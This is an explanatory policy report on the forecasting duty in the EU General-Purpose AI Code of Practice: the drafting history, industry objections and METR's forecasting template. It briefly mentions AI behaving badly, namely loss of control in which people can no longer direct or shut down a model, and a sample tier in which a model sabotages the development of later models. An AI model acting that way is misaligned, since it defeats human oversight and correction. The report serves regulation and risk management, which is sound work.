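# Provider forecasts of reaching higher systemic-risk tiers in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

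## What is the forecasting measure, and why would a regulator want it?

The forecasting measure in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") commits developers of the most capable AI models to sorting their models' risks into tiers and estimating when they will have a model in a higher tier than any they have now. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The first draft, from November 2024, called these forecasts "best effort estimates". The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) drops that phrase but keeps the duty, in Measure 1.1 of the Safety and Security chapter.

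A developer may give its estimate as a single date, a range or a probability distribution, and must explain the reasoning, assumptions and uncertainties behind it. The estimate is useful first of all to the developer, because protections for a dangerous model take time to build and a company that knows roughly when it will need them can start early enough. It also gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, some notice of where development is heading.

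### The law behind the Code

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products. Every "provider" (a company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market) has basic duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test their models by state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers (Article 55, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*).

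The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. A model is presumed to belong to the class of models with systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets that condition or after learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capability or impact.

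The experts who wrote the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be in this group, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They also warned that the training threshold might soon cover far more models than that, and urged the Commission to update it.

Article 55 does not mention forecasts. The closest basis for them is the duty to assess and reduce risks, which covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Article 56 leaves the detail to codes of practice. The AI Office must encourage these codes, which should cover procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks.

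The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three groups responsible for safety and security. By the European Commission's count, more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part from July 2024 onwards. The experts held three rounds of consultation, with over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Nearly 430 submissions fed into the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) alone. In its announcement, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the Commission gave participants two weeks to comment and expected a finished text in May 2025, but the experts finished in July.

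Providers have had to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, as the European Commission confirmed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can now demand information and access to models, require a provider to reduce a risk, and in serious cases request that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission says it still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", its continuing talks with providers about their practices, and to keep the formal powers in reserve.

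The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended parts of the AI Act but did not change these dates. The law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. That is a separate category, which depends on the product or use and not on how capable the underlying model is.

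### What a signature proves

The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but signing it proves little. Under the Code's objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Digital Omnibus similarly states that codes have limited legal effect and carry no presumption of conformity. (Under such a presumption, a company that follows an official European standard counts as compliant, to the extent that the standard covers its duties, unless someone shows otherwise.) The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal act and give it general validity across the EU.

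The European Commission (2025) told prospective signatories that it would focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, such as a gap analysis comparing its measures with those in the Code, and may receive more requests for information and model access. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

Providers therefore take on the duty to forecast by signing the Code. A provider that has not signed can fairly reply that no article of the Act requires a forecast, though it would have to account for the missing forecast in a gap analysis. A signatory that omits the forecast has broken a commitment, but it is less clear whether it has also breached Article 55, since the AI Office would presumably have to show that the provider's risk assessment was inadequate without the forecast.

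Most of the leading developers have signed the Code. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the whole Code, lists xAI for the Safety and Security chapter only, and does not list Meta.

### Frameworks and tiers

The forecast belongs in the Safety and Security Framework, in which a signatory sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must review the Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has grounds to think the Framework is no longer adequate.

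Companies were making commitments about dangerous capabilities before the Code existed. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by the think tank interface, traces the Code, a compliance tool for binding rules, back to the voluntary safety commitments that industry leaders signed in Seoul. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

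A Framework centres on systemic risk tiers, which the provider defines within limits that Samwald and colleagues set in Measure 4.1. Tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, although the provider may add other metrics, such as the model's behavioural tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie above the model under assessment, so there is always a next tier to forecast.

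A provider might define two risk tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches the first if it makes a trained hacker faster, and the second if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems with little human help. In its Framework, the provider commits to selling access to second-tier models only to vetted customers, monitoring use for signs of an attack, and guarding the models' weights against state-backed intruders. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the provider's controls. Under Measure 1.1, the provider is asked to set out the tiers, the protections for each tier, and the dates when it expects to reach higher tiers. The dates indicate when the protections will need to be in place.

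The chapter has a list of four "specified" systemic risks that every signatory has to consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including help that lowers the barriers for malicious actors;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure;
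- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

Providers must define tiers for these four risks, so they must also make forecasts for them. A provider may identify other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights. If tiers do not suit such a risk, the provider can use different criteria to decide what is acceptable, and it then does not have to estimate timelines for that risk.

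### Why a date matters

Some protections are quick to add, but others, most clearly security against theft, take longer. At a minimum, signatories must plan for insiders and for a team of roughly ten experienced professionals who have major attack infrastructure and spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. When the Code was new, the European Commission accepted that signatories might need time to put the cybersecurity measures in place, and promised to treat them as acting in good faith in the meantime.

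Suppose the security work for tier two takes nine months. A provider that learns it has reached tier two only when it tests a finished model is nine months short of the protection its own Framework prescribes. Under Measure 4.2 it may proceed with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable, so it would have to stop and wait, or reduce the risk some other way. It would also have a strong motive to decide that the tests did not really show tier two. Keeping the model off the market does not remove the problem, because thieves can steal the weights from the company's own servers. That is presumably why the estimate in Measure 1.1 concerns when a provider will *have* such a model, which may be well before it releases one.

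A forecast lets a provider start preparing earlier, and the early end of the forecast matters more than the middle. Suppose a provider needs nine months to prepare for tier two. Its median estimate is that it will reach the tier in 18 months, but it sees a one-in-ten chance of getting there within ten. If it will accept at most a one-in-ten chance of being unprepared, it has one month to spare, rather than the nine months implied by the median. A single best-guess date would hide this, which is a good reason to let providers answer with ranges and distributions.

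The case for forecasting is strongest for protections that are both slow and expensive to put in place. The chapter does have other warning devices. Signatories run lighter tests at set points along a model's life, such as after a given amount of training. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they also add a safety margin, which has to allow for improvements in capability after the assessment. But tests can only measure a model that already exists in some form, so they may give only weeks of notice. That is enough time to add a filter to the model's outputs, but probably not enough to rebuild the security of a data centre. A cautious provider could avoid the need for a forecast by putting the tier-two protections in place today, but it would then be paying early, perhaps years early, for something it might not need.

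Several other duties in the chapter are hard to carry out without some view of the timeline. Under Measure 4.2, signatories have to act when it is reasonably foreseeable that a risk will "soon" become unacceptable, not only once it has. Their security goal has to reflect their models' current and expected capabilities. When they review the Framework, they have to consider how they will develop and use models over the next 12 months.

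### What the AI Office gains

The supervisor is interested in more than whether one company is ready. The first draft listed visibility into trends in general-purpose AI among its objectives. The final chapter does not; its stated objectives are about demonstrating compliance and letting the AI Office assess it. But before placing a model on the market, a provider must still send the office a report that includes a high-level account of how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ in capability. Samwald and colleagues also added a recital stating that the office will understand information about future developments as subject to change, so a provider that forecasts reaching a tier in 2028 and reaches it in 2027 has not misled anyone on that ground alone.

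The AI Office seems to need help looking ahead. In their statement, the chairs and vice-chairs complained that it lacked the capacity to scan trends at the frontier of AI development, that its staff were always working to urgent deadlines, and that looking ahead was nobody's job. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit. They did not mention provider forecasts in that passage, but forecasts could help because providers know their own training plans and unreleased test results, which officials in Brussels do not. If three companies expected to reach a new biological risk tier within the year, the office could prepare its own evaluations, find specialists, or raise the matter in its compliance dialogues before any of the models existed.

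Outsiders will see less of these forecasts than the AI Office does. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes a duty to publish only high-level summaries of Frameworks, and only when that is needed to reduce risks. Even with every unredacted copy, the AI Office cannot directly compare the estimates, because each provider defines its own tiers. Two companies may both forecast "tier two by late 2027" and be describing very different models.

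## How did the wording change, and did the measure survive?

The forecasting measure appears in all three drafts and the final Code, but the experts rewrote it at every stage. It began as a single sentence, grew into a detailed measure with a numerical target, and ended as one clause that covers only the next tier for each risk. The words "best effort" lasted until the third draft. By then the experts had added a duty to explain the estimate. They kept that duty, which probably matters more than the "best effort" wording.

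### The four texts

The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Under Sub-Measure 9.4 of that draft, which the European Commission released for comment, providers would give "best effort estimates" of when they expected to develop a model that triggered certain "systemic risk indicators". Each provider would choose its own indicators, one for every capability, behavioural tendency or other feature of a model that could lead to a systemic risk. A separate provision covered tiers, and the drafters were still asking readers what the tiers should be. A provider might therefore have forecast when a model would trigger an indicator without saying when new protections would be needed.

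Five weeks later, Measure 4.4 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) tied the forecast to tiers. A provider would estimate when it would reach each tier it had not yet reached, and say how uncertain that estimate was. It would also describe the "intermediary milestones" it expected to see on the way. For a cyber tier, a milestone might be a certain score on a test of finding software flaws.

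The second draft also had a key performance indicator (KPI), a numerical compliance target, for this measure. KPI 4.4.1 was the percentage of unreached tiers for which the provider had a best-effort estimate, with a target of 100%. The draft labelled it a "potential" KPI and described all its KPIs as preliminary. The AI Office could have checked this one quickly, but it measured only whether estimates existed, so a provider could have scored 100% by writing "between 2026 and 2050" beside every tier.

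The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, with safety and security in a separate document, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Under Measure II.1.3, the forecasting provision in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), providers would use "best efforts and state-of-the-art methods" to estimate when they "reasonably foresee" first developing a model with the capabilities that a tier depends on. They would give numbers where possible and explain their assumptions, justifications and reasons for any uncertainty. This is the only version in which the measure itself states the purpose of the estimates, which is to help providers prepare mitigations.

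The second draft let a provider define a tier by the harm it expected. The drafters explained that they had moved from tiers to capabilities because respondents objected that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities. That seems right, because the damage a model does depends on who uses it and how well others defend themselves, whereas a provider can at least test what its own models can do.

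In the final chapter, dated 10 July 2025, Samwald and colleagues made the measure an untitled item in a list of what a Framework must contain. They also had providers forecast tiers again instead of capabilities. This had a limited effect, because Measure 4.1 now requires providers to define their tiers by capability. One sample tier in the third draft was a model that sabotages the development of later models. A provider could have argued that this tier needed no forecast because it describes something a model does, not a capability. Under the final text, the provider would have to define the tier at least partly by the ability to sabotage, and then forecast it like any other.

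| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 November 2024 | 19 December 2024 | 11 March 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
| Provision | Sub-Measure 9.4 | Measure 4.4 | Measure II.1.3 | Measure 1.1(2)(c) |
| Standard | Best effort | Best effort | Best efforts, state-of-the-art methods and reasonable foresight | Reasonable foresight |
| Event to forecast | A model that triggers the risk indicators | A model that reaches each tier not yet reached | The first model with the capabilities behind a tier, if no model on the market has them | A model above the highest tier that any existing model has reached, for each risk with tiers |
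| Form | Open | Ranges or probability distributions allowed | Numbers where possible, such as ranges or distributions | Ranges or distributions allowed |
| Explanation | None | Uncertainty | Assumptions, justifications, uncertainty and its causes | Justifications, including assumptions and uncertainties |
| Milestones | None | Yes | None in this measure | None |
| Estimates made with other providers | No mention | No mention | Allowed in a possible recital | Allowed in the measure |
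| KPI | None | Potential KPI, target 100% | None | None |

### What providers no longer have to do

The most important loss is the forecast for tiers beyond the next one. Suppose a provider has two cyber tiers ahead of it and expects to reach the second one eight months after the first. The third draft says that some mitigations, particularly in security, may take up to a year to put in place. If the second tier needs a year of security work, the provider has to start four months before it reaches the first tier. Under the second draft, it would have had dates for both tiers from the outset. The final text still requires it to describe the protections for both, but it need not estimate when it will reach the second until it has reached the first. A careful provider will forecast both anyway, which the Code allows.

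The final text also no longer guarantees a forecast for the tier that matters most. The second and third drafts required providers to mark at least one tier as unacceptable, at least in the absence of adequate safeguards. Measure 4.1 of the final chapter requires only that some tier lie above the current model. The provider decides where to put that tier, subject to the general requirement that tiers be appropriate. It could choose a tier just above the current model that calls for few new protections, or one that it does not expect to reach for many years.

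The wording also has a gap. The estimate concerns a model that exceeds the highest tier "already reached", so a provider that has not reached any tier for some risk could argue that it has nothing to exceed. This argument is weak because signatories accept in a recital that they will interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, which implies that such a provider should forecast its first tier.

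The forecasting requirement also covers fewer risks. The second draft required providers to set tiers for every systemic risk they identified, and large-scale illegal discrimination was one of the five that every provider had to consider. The third draft made tiers optional for risks outside a selected list, after respondents said that tiers do not suit every risk. Discrimination is not among the four specified risks in the final chapter, so a provider may not need to make forecasts for it.

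The milestones disappeared in two steps. The third draft took them out of the forecasting measure but brought back risk indicators elsewhere, as numerical early-warning signs of progress towards a tier. Providers had to consider defining at least one for every tier. The final measures contain no such indicators, which makes a forecast harder to check before its date arrives. If a provider expects to reach a tier in 2029 and names a test score that it expects in 2027, the AI Office can check in 2027 whether the forecast is on course.

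The drafters removed KPIs from the whole Code in the third draft and told readers not to expect any in the final version. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. They did not comment on KPI 4.4.1, but in notes on other measures they called KPIs inflexible or vulnerable to "specification gaming", which means meeting the letter of a target while missing its point. KPI 4.4.1 was vulnerable to such gaming, and its removal did little harm. The written justification in the final text is a better test of quality, though it takes more work to assess.

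The final Code also dropped two supporting duties from the third draft. Measure II.4.13 would have required providers to use their best efforts to build forecasting into the evaluations most relevant to their highest tiers. They could have done this by running scaling experiments, which show how performance changes with a model's size or computing power, or by comparing successive generations of models. Measure II.1.5 would have required them to refine and validate their estimates over time, for instance by comparing them with historical trends. Signatories to the final Code can still do both, but their Frameworks can be complete without either.

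Providers gained permission to draw on forecasts, surveys and other estimates "produced with other providers". In the third draft, this was only possible material for a recital, and it referred to industry groups as intermediaries. Samwald and colleagues put it in the measure itself and left out the industry groups. A provider "may take into account" a joint forecast, but its estimate must still concern its own models. An industry-wide median would not be enough for a company well ahead of its competitors or well behind them.

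### Does "reasonably foresee" ask for less than "best effort"?

In the third draft, the drafters added "reasonably foresee" to the same sentence as "best efforts", and in the final text they deleted "best efforts". In the third draft, "best efforts" describes how hard the provider must work on its estimate, while "reasonably foresee" describes the date it arrives at. The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" and "state of the art" but neither of these phrases.

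The deletion loosens the duty in one way, because a provider that only has to be reasonable can more easily argue that a simpler method was good enough. A commitment to best efforts and state-of-the-art methods would have made it hard to justify skipping a useful experiment that the provider had the resources to run.

But a provider can be sincere and still fail the reasonableness standard. Suppose each of a company's last three models, spaced six months apart, covered about a quarter of the original distance to a cyber tier. At that pace the next model will reach it. If the company forecasts the tier for 2032, it has to explain in writing why progress will slow so sharply. Showing that its staff worked hard on the forecast is not enough. The company may have a good explanation, such as evidence that the last quarter is much harder than the first three.

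A provider would find it hard to argue that the phrase "reasonably foresee" excuses it from giving a timeline if it cannot foresee reaching the tier. The final text calls for estimates for every risk with tiers and lets providers express doubt through wide ranges or probability distributions. A provider can answer "a 10% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2033" if it gives reasons, but it cannot leave the estimate blank.

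Other provisions also keep some of the old standard. The Framework as a whole must be state-of-the-art, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice, and the AI Office could argue that this requirement covers the Framework's estimates. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must still use "best efforts" to monitor their models after release for information relevant to the timelines, for example by collecting user feedback or looking for signs of their models' use in known malware. A provider that made no attempt to gather such evidence would break that commitment even if its estimate looked reasonable.

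Overall, the final clause is stricter than the first two drafts, under which a provider could have given dates without reasons, but somewhat less strict than the third.

### General trends are a separate matter

Measure 3.1 of the final chapter also mentions forecasting, but as one of eight suggested ways for providers to gather information that is not tied to a particular model when they analyse a systemic risk. These forecasts cover general trends, such as growth in computing power, data and energy use, or in algorithmic efficiency (how much a developer can achieve with the same computing power). The drafters had kept them separate from the forecasting measure since the first draft.

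A trend forecast cannot replace the estimate in Measure 1.1. If a provider predicts that the industry will use three times as much computing power next year, the AI Office still does not know when that provider will reach its next cyber tier. The provider can use the prediction to work out a date and could cite it as one of its assumptions. The provider must give an estimate for each risk with tiers, but it may use methods other than trend forecasting in its risk analysis.

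### Keeping the estimate current

Under Measure 1.3, signatories update their Frameworks as appropriate to keep the information in them current, including the timelines. The yearly review is therefore the latest point for an update. One ground for an earlier review is that a model has developed, or is likely to develop, materially different capabilities. A provider with that kind of evidence in March should not wait until a November review to update its forecast.

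Providers must give each update a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the Framework has changed, so a provider that moves its forecast for a tier from 2029 to 2027 has to record the reason. The final text does not require providers to score their earlier forecasts against what happened, but the AI Office can compare successive versions and do that itself.

The five-business-day deadline for giving the office an unredacted copy also applies to updates. It starts only once an update has the approvals required by the company's governance procedures, so internal sign-off can delay a revised forecast. The AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to the information once the office has it.

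Under the third draft, the office would also have received forecasts for individual models. Within four weeks of notifying the office about a model with systemic risk, a provider would have sent an assessment with all available forecasts, including the tier it expected that model to reach. Under the final text, the office receives the provider's Framework at about the same stage, but the Framework gives estimates for each risk and need not identify which model will reach a higher tier.

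The drafters also cut back publication. Under the third draft, a provider could meet its transparency duty by publishing its Framework with redactions, so its forecasts would have become public unless it had grounds to remove them, such as commercial sensitivity. Measure 10.2 of the final chapter keeps only a limited duty to publish a summary, and a provider is exempt if all its models count as "similarly safe or safer" than models that have already met the Code's conditions for a safe reference. The summary does not have to include timelines, so a provider can give its dates only to the AI Office.

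## What did industry and civil society object to?

Very few published objections concern the forecasting measure itself. One trade association commented on it directly in the first round of consultation, and Microsoft later opposed a related duty to send forecasts for individual models to the AI Office. Other critics wrote about paperwork, trade secrets, the choice of risks, or the power the Code leaves to companies. Some of their arguments would also count against forecasting.

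### What is on the record

The public record of objections is thin, partly because of the consultation's rules. The AI Office collected comments through a survey and promised to keep the answers confidential. It also met model providers in separate workshops, which CSIS expected to matter more than the open working groups. The public can read only what organisations published, what leaked, and what organisations sent to governments that keep a lobby register.

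ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, wanted providers to forecast only risks that are foreseeable and reasonably related to a model's intended uses. It said this in response to the survey's question about Sub-Measure 9.4, the first draft's forecasting provision. But ACT gave almost the same answer to most of the survey's questions on risk assessment, so this was hardly a considered objection to forecasting. It also doubted that predetermined tiers would always be appropriate.

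Microsoft's German subsidiary sent two relevant papers to the economy ministry and filed them in the German parliament's lobby register, under the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). In the earlier one, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, from February 2025, Microsoft called much of the draft too prescriptive. It opposed fixed percentages of engineering hours, reports every six months, and "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators. It did not mention Measure 4.4, the draft's forecasting provision. But the paper is only two pages long, and the register entry lists five other papers besides these two, so the omission is weak evidence that Microsoft had no objection.

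A group of model providers also did not object to Measure 4.4 in their joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. The paper does not name them, but Google's German subsidiary filed it under *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). The providers objected to "pre-defined milestones" in Measure 6.2, but those milestones were for risk assessment during training and were separate from the ones that accompanied forecasts. They added that individual companies might comment further. Google had sent the economy ministry a 102-page paper a month earlier, according to the Lobbyregister (2025).

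Two of the companies' requests in the joint paper resemble changes the drafters made, but the companies did not necessarily cause those changes. They asked for "reasonable efforts" in place of "best efforts" in a copyright measure. The final forecasting clause also no longer mentions best efforts and refers to what providers "reasonably foresee", but the request did not concern that clause. The companies also wanted large-scale discrimination taken off the list of risks that every provider must consider. The drafters removed it, which ended the automatic duty to forecast that risk, but they had already raised the question themselves in their feedback form.

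Other industry groups criticised the Code more generally. BSA (2024), the software industry association, wanted risk assessments and audits to be voluntary. Twelve digital associations found the third draft's reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. *AI Act Code of Practice*, another paper from Google's register entry, raised concerns that the Code would undermine the Act and harm European competitiveness.

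The forecasting measure alone seems a modest burden, since a company that plans its training runs already has many of the inputs. Small developers may find it harder, though the final chapter allows them simplified compliance where proportionate.

### Microsoft and the four-week forecast

The clearest published objection to a duty involving forecasts came from Microsoft. In its April 2025 paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the drafters to remove Measure II.9.2. The measure would have required an early assessment of each new model, due four weeks after notification. The assessment would have covered capability forecasts, potential systemic risks, and plans for evaluating and reducing those risks.

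Microsoft objected mainly to the timing, because notification can come long before training ends. If a provider gave notice in mid-January and finished training in June, the assessment would be due in mid-February, about four months before anyone could test the finished model. Microsoft argued that an assessment at that stage would be premature, incomplete and misleading. It also thought the measure duplicated the Framework and the report that providers submit when they place a model on the market.

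This is a good argument against judging whether the protections for an unfinished model are adequate. It is a weaker argument against forecasts, which are useful only before test results are available, and the draft asked only for forecasts that already existed. Microsoft did not ask the drafters to delete Measure II.1.3, which put company-wide timelines in the Framework, and it suggested moving the appropriate parts of II.9.2 into the Framework and the later report.

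The final chapter has no such early assessment, only the four-week deadline for the Framework. Microsoft therefore got most of what it wanted on this point, but its paper may not have been the reason. It had addressed the paper to a German ministry, and other providers could have made the same point in the survey or the workshops. Microsoft also wanted harmful manipulation removed from the main list of risks, but the drafters kept it, so providers must still forecast it.

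ALLAI, a Dutch AI policy organisation, complained in *GPAI Code of Practice*, its commentary on the final text, that the Code does not require model-specific reporting before deployment. This is overstated, because a provider must send the AI Office a report before it places a model on the market, as ALLAI explains in the same commentary. The complaint is fairer for the months before that, when a company may already be using a powerful model internally and the office may have no forecast for it.

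### Would the forecasts be any good?

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing open models, came closest to arguing that such forecasts are unreliable. In *EU AI Act* (2025), its comments on the third draft, it welcomed plans to update the Code regularly because this would let companies focus on more immediate risks instead of trying to "predict the state of the technology years in the future". It expected algorithms, hardware and deployment to change significantly over that time. Hugging Face was not criticising the forecasting measure here, but its reasoning applies to any long-range estimate.

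The best reply is that a company that refuses to forecast must still decide whether to start building protections now, and if it waits, it is betting that it will not need them soon. Suppose that starting now costs €10 million and would prevent a product delay costing €100 million that could occur if the company were unprepared. Starting now is then worthwhile if the chance of that delay is above 10%. A forecaster who cannot tell a 40% chance from a 60% chance can still make the right decision, because both are well above 10%.

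A wrong forecast does more harm when it confidently gives a date that is too late. A forecast of "not before 2032" gives managers a reason to postpone expensive security work, which they might have postponed less with no forecast at all. Tests may then reveal the mistake too late to put the slowest protections in place. This is a reason to make providers explain and revise their estimates, and to scrutinize the most distant ones most closely.

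Vagueness is harder to deal with, since a provider can protect itself by giving a range too wide to be wrong. ALLAI saw a similar problem with evaluations, warning in its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) that a term as vague as "best-in-class" might lead providers to do the minimum and believe they had complied. ALLAI later found the final text clearer about evaluations, but the forecasting measure still prescribes no method or minimum precision.

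The duty to give reasons helps somewhat. A provider that answers "2027 to 2045" has to explain its assumptions, and the AI Office can ask what would have to happen for the early date to be right. A rule against wide ranges would be worse, because it would push providers to claim more confidence than they have. But a determined provider can still write a long justification for an uninformative range, and the final text does little to prevent this.

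### Trade secrets and blame

A forecast could reveal much about a company's plans, especially if the reasons given for it include the date of the next training run or how much computing power that run will use. The providers' joint paper raised concerns about trade secrets in other disclosures, such as model parameters and details of each training stage. It did not mention forecasts, but a rival could learn as much from a well-explained one.

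The final *Safety & Security Chapter* addresses confidentiality in recital (d), under which the AI Office will handle what signatories send it in accordance with Article 78 of the AI Act. That article requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Since providers need not publish their timelines, a rival would probably have to rely on a leak to learn them. Leaks happen, but a provider can reduce the damage by explaining its assumptions without including every detail of its plans.

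A provider might also fear that the AI Office will hold a wrong forecast against it. Recital (d) treats forecasts as subject to change, but it does not excuse a forecast that the provider never believed or failed to update after its own tests contradicted it.

Forecasts could also be used outside the AI Office. If a model caused serious harm, a claimant who obtained the forecast could use it as evidence that the company had foreseen the danger, so company lawyers may want cautious wording. But a company that predicted the danger and prepared for it would have a better defence than one that had never considered it. A company that predicted the danger and did nothing would be in the worst position, and it is hard to see why a regulator should protect it from that.

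### Are the risks too speculative?

Hugging Face accepted cyber offence as a concrete risk that developers can measure and reduce. It objected to making every provider assess the other three risks on the main list, and called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It argued that without an established scientific consensus, small and open developers could not show that they had done enough, while richer companies could at least produce something that looked relevant. It suggested moving the three risks to the optional list, which under the third draft would have made both tiers and forecasts for them optional.

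This was a judgement about the evidence in March 2025, whereas a forecast is about later models. Hugging Face also quoted a study that found no immediate biological risk from current models but recommended better ways to understand how future ones could increase it. A provider that thinks a tier is decades away can say so and explain why. The final chapter also supports looking ahead, because signatories accept in recital (g) that they should consider where current research and adoption trends lead when they identify systemic risks.

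Part of the objection still holds, because a provider has to define a measurable tier before it can forecast when its models will reach it. If experts disagree about what loss of control would look like in a test, the forecast date for a loss-of-control tier may reflect how the provider defined the tier more than what it expects of its models.

ACT proposed that providers forecast only risks related to intended uses, which would have narrowed the measure much further. No developer intends its model to help someone make a nerve agent, so this limit could exclude some of the main dangers the chapter covers. Foreseeability is a more sensible limit, and the Act's definition of systemic risk already refers to "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects.

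### Calls for a stronger Code

Civil society groups generally wanted a stricter Code, but their published demands were mostly about issues other than tier forecasts. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, registered mandatory testing by qualified independent third parties as its aim in *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025). The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) objected that the third draft weakened transparency and the protection of fundamental rights. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, warned that the Code might merely legitimise what companies already do.

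Some groups objected to the drafting process. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both monitor lobbying, concluded that large technology companies had structural advantages from early on, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. ALLAI complained that several closed workshops with providers followed the open rounds of feedback. The public cannot know whether providers argued for a narrower forecasting measure in those workshops.

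In 2024, ALLAI asked for a forecasting method to keep the Code's list of risks up to date, which would not show when a particular company expects to reach a tier. ALLAI later rejected the tiers. It argued that no systemic risk is acceptable and that commercial companies should not decide otherwise. If the drafters had fully accepted this argument, providers would have had no tiers to forecast.

As a milder change, a public body could define common tiers. The forecasts would then be much more useful, because the AI Office could compare them across companies. But officials would have to agree on the tiers and keep revising them as the science changed. Microsoft's complaint about locking in rapidly evolving practices would be partly justified here.

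Publishing the forecasts would let outside experts check them and compare them with what happened. But companies would probably write less if rivals and journalists could read every assumption. The AI Office could instead publish a combined estimate without company names. With so few providers in the group, though, a well-informed rival might still work out what each company had forecast.

Penalties for missed forecasts would be a mistake. If the AI Office fined companies whose models reached a tier earlier than predicted, they would all predict early dates, and the office could no longer tell a real warning from a precaution. It would do better to penalise a provider that gives no reasons for its forecast, or one that keeps an old date after its own evidence has changed.

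## How can a provider make such an estimate, and what has been done so far?

The Code prescribes no forecasting method, but METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template with a forecasting section. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own. The section leaves blanks for the developer to enter the chance that it will exceed its current tier within a given number of months, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates for exceeding it, and its justification, assumptions and main uncertainties. The 10th percentile date is the date by which the developer sees a 10% chance of exceeding the tier.

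METR kept this section when it revised the template in November 2025, but warned that it does not consider the document state-of-the-art. The hard part of filling in the template is finding the numbers.

### Making the tier measurable

A model reaches METR's sample tier for cyber offence if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. One of METR's tiers for loss of control applies the same measure to machine-learning projects. Tiers like these suit forecasting because METR has measured how the length of tasks that models can complete has grown since 2019.

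METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, which it calls the model's "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model six times on each. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the experts needed. The 50% time horizon is the expert time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model takes, which is usually much less time than the expert needs.

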